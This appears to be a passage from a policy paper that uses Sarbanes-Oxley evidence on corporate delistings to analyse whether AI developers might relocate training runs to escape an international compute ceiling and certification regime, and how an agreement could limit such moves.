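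The timing of the departures suggests that the signature was not their main cause. Departures increased after the SEC proposed its rules on internal controls and fell after February 2004, when it gave companies more time to comply, even though officers had to certify throughout.

Researchers disagree about whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act led more companies to go private, which means that a few owners buy all the shares and trading stops. Leuz and colleagues found no increase after the act. An earlier study by Engel, Hayes and Wang had found one, but it included companies whose shares still traded. *Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, by Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley, compared American takeover targets with foreign ones that the act did not cover. Its results suggest that the act pushed small companies out of public markets during its first year.

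The closest parallel to AI developers choosing a country is foreign companies choosing where to list their shares. Piotroski and Srinivasan studied foreign companies that listed in the United States or Britain between 1995 and 2006, before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Large companies' preferences did not change after the Act, but small companies became about 28 percent less likely to choose Nasdaq over AIM, London's junior market.

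The American share of foreign listings may also have fallen for reasons other than the act. AIM was growing quickly, and the European Union was adopting accounting standards that made a London listing easier. Changes in the kind of company seeking a foreign listing explained nearly half of the fall. Piotroski and Srinivasan allowed for such factors and still found that the act had an effect, but they warn that causes are hard to establish from an event like this.

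The evidence from departures is open to similar doubts. Piotroski and Srinivasan cite a count of 96 foreign companies that ended their SEC registration from 2002 to 2005, compared with 22 from 1990 to 2001. In research described in NBER's *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?*, Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz studied 144 departures from 2002 to 2008 and found that the companies that left had been growing more slowly and needed less capital than those that stayed. Departures also spiked in 2007, when the SEC made leaving easier. However, in *An examination of the impact of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act*, Yang, Carr and colleagues (2013) found that foreign companies that chose to leave had weaker governance on average, which again suggests that some wanted less scrutiny.

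An AI agreement does not benefit when a badly governed developer leaves, because that developer can still train a dangerous model. In this it differs from a stock market, which may be better off without badly governed companies because investors can avoid them.

### What ties training to a place

A company can move its share listing without moving equipment. Training needs chips and electricity, but how much these tie a developer to one country depends on the size of the run. The table assumes 40 percent utilisation, $2 per chip-hour and 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling.

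| | Run of 10^26 FLOP | Run of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed to finish in 30 days | 97,500 | 975 |
| Power | 137 megawatts | 1.4 megawatts |
| Rental cost | $140 million | $1.4 million |

A developer planning the larger run would struggle to find enough spare computing capacity in a new country at short notice. The smaller run is at the MIRI draft's ceiling, and X could rent enough chips for it abroad without moving any staff. A low ceiling therefore makes both relocation and cheating easier.

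American export controls now restrict some developers much more than others. The November rule on remote access makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent large amounts of computing abroad, but does not stop an American or British developer from renting the same chips in a third country.

The need for staff may tie developers to their home country less than it used to. Large models have had hundreds of contributors, many of whom would not want to emigrate. But AI agents now do much of the work at the largest developers, so a smaller team might be enough. Staff can also start a training run on foreign chips without leaving the country. For runs near the ceiling, the home state's legal power over the company and its staff is probably a stronger tie than anything physical.

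### Full and partial membership

What a developer gains by moving depends mostly on how many states have joined the agreement.

| Move | Nearly every state has joined | Many states have not |
|---|---|---|
| New legal headquarters, same chips and staff | Little, since the old host can still regulate the site | Little, for the same reason |
| Rented chips abroad | Little, since the host enforces the same ceiling | Escape from the ceiling, unless home law covers the run |
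| Chips, staff and headquarters all abroad | Perhaps a more lenient prosecutor | Escape from the ceiling, inspections and certificate |

Even if nearly every state joined the agreement, the certificate could still influence where developers train their models if some states punished lying on it much less than others. Few developers would rebuild a data centre only to reduce their chief executive's possible sentence, and a common minimum offence would remove most of the advantage of moving.

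If only some countries join the agreement, a developer could gain a lot by moving training abroad, but most of that gain would come from escaping the ceiling. The certificate might still persuade an executive to move if they accept the ceiling but fear a trial over an honest mistake. It also makes a partial move harder, because a group-wide certificate would still cover X's foreign runs as long as X kept its parent company at home.

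Membership can attract developers too. Piotroski and Srinivasan identified companies worth about $24.6 billion that chose American exchanges after 2002 although earlier listing patterns pointed to London, and companies worth about $36.5 billion that did the reverse. Most of those that chose American exchanges came from emerging economies, and strict American rules may have helped them win investors' trust. A developer from a country that others distrust might likewise accept certification in return for chips or foreign customers, particularly if non-members could not get them.

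States would also have to plan for departures before the agreement takes effect. American companies began leaving in greater numbers in the first quarter after Sarbanes-Oxley passed, long before the most expensive rules applied. An AI agreement could require developers to register their chips and large models when governments sign it, and to get permission before sending either to a non-member. A developer that left would have to file a final certificate covering everything it took. The restrictions should not extend to staff, because researchers who feared they could not leave might never come to work in a member state.
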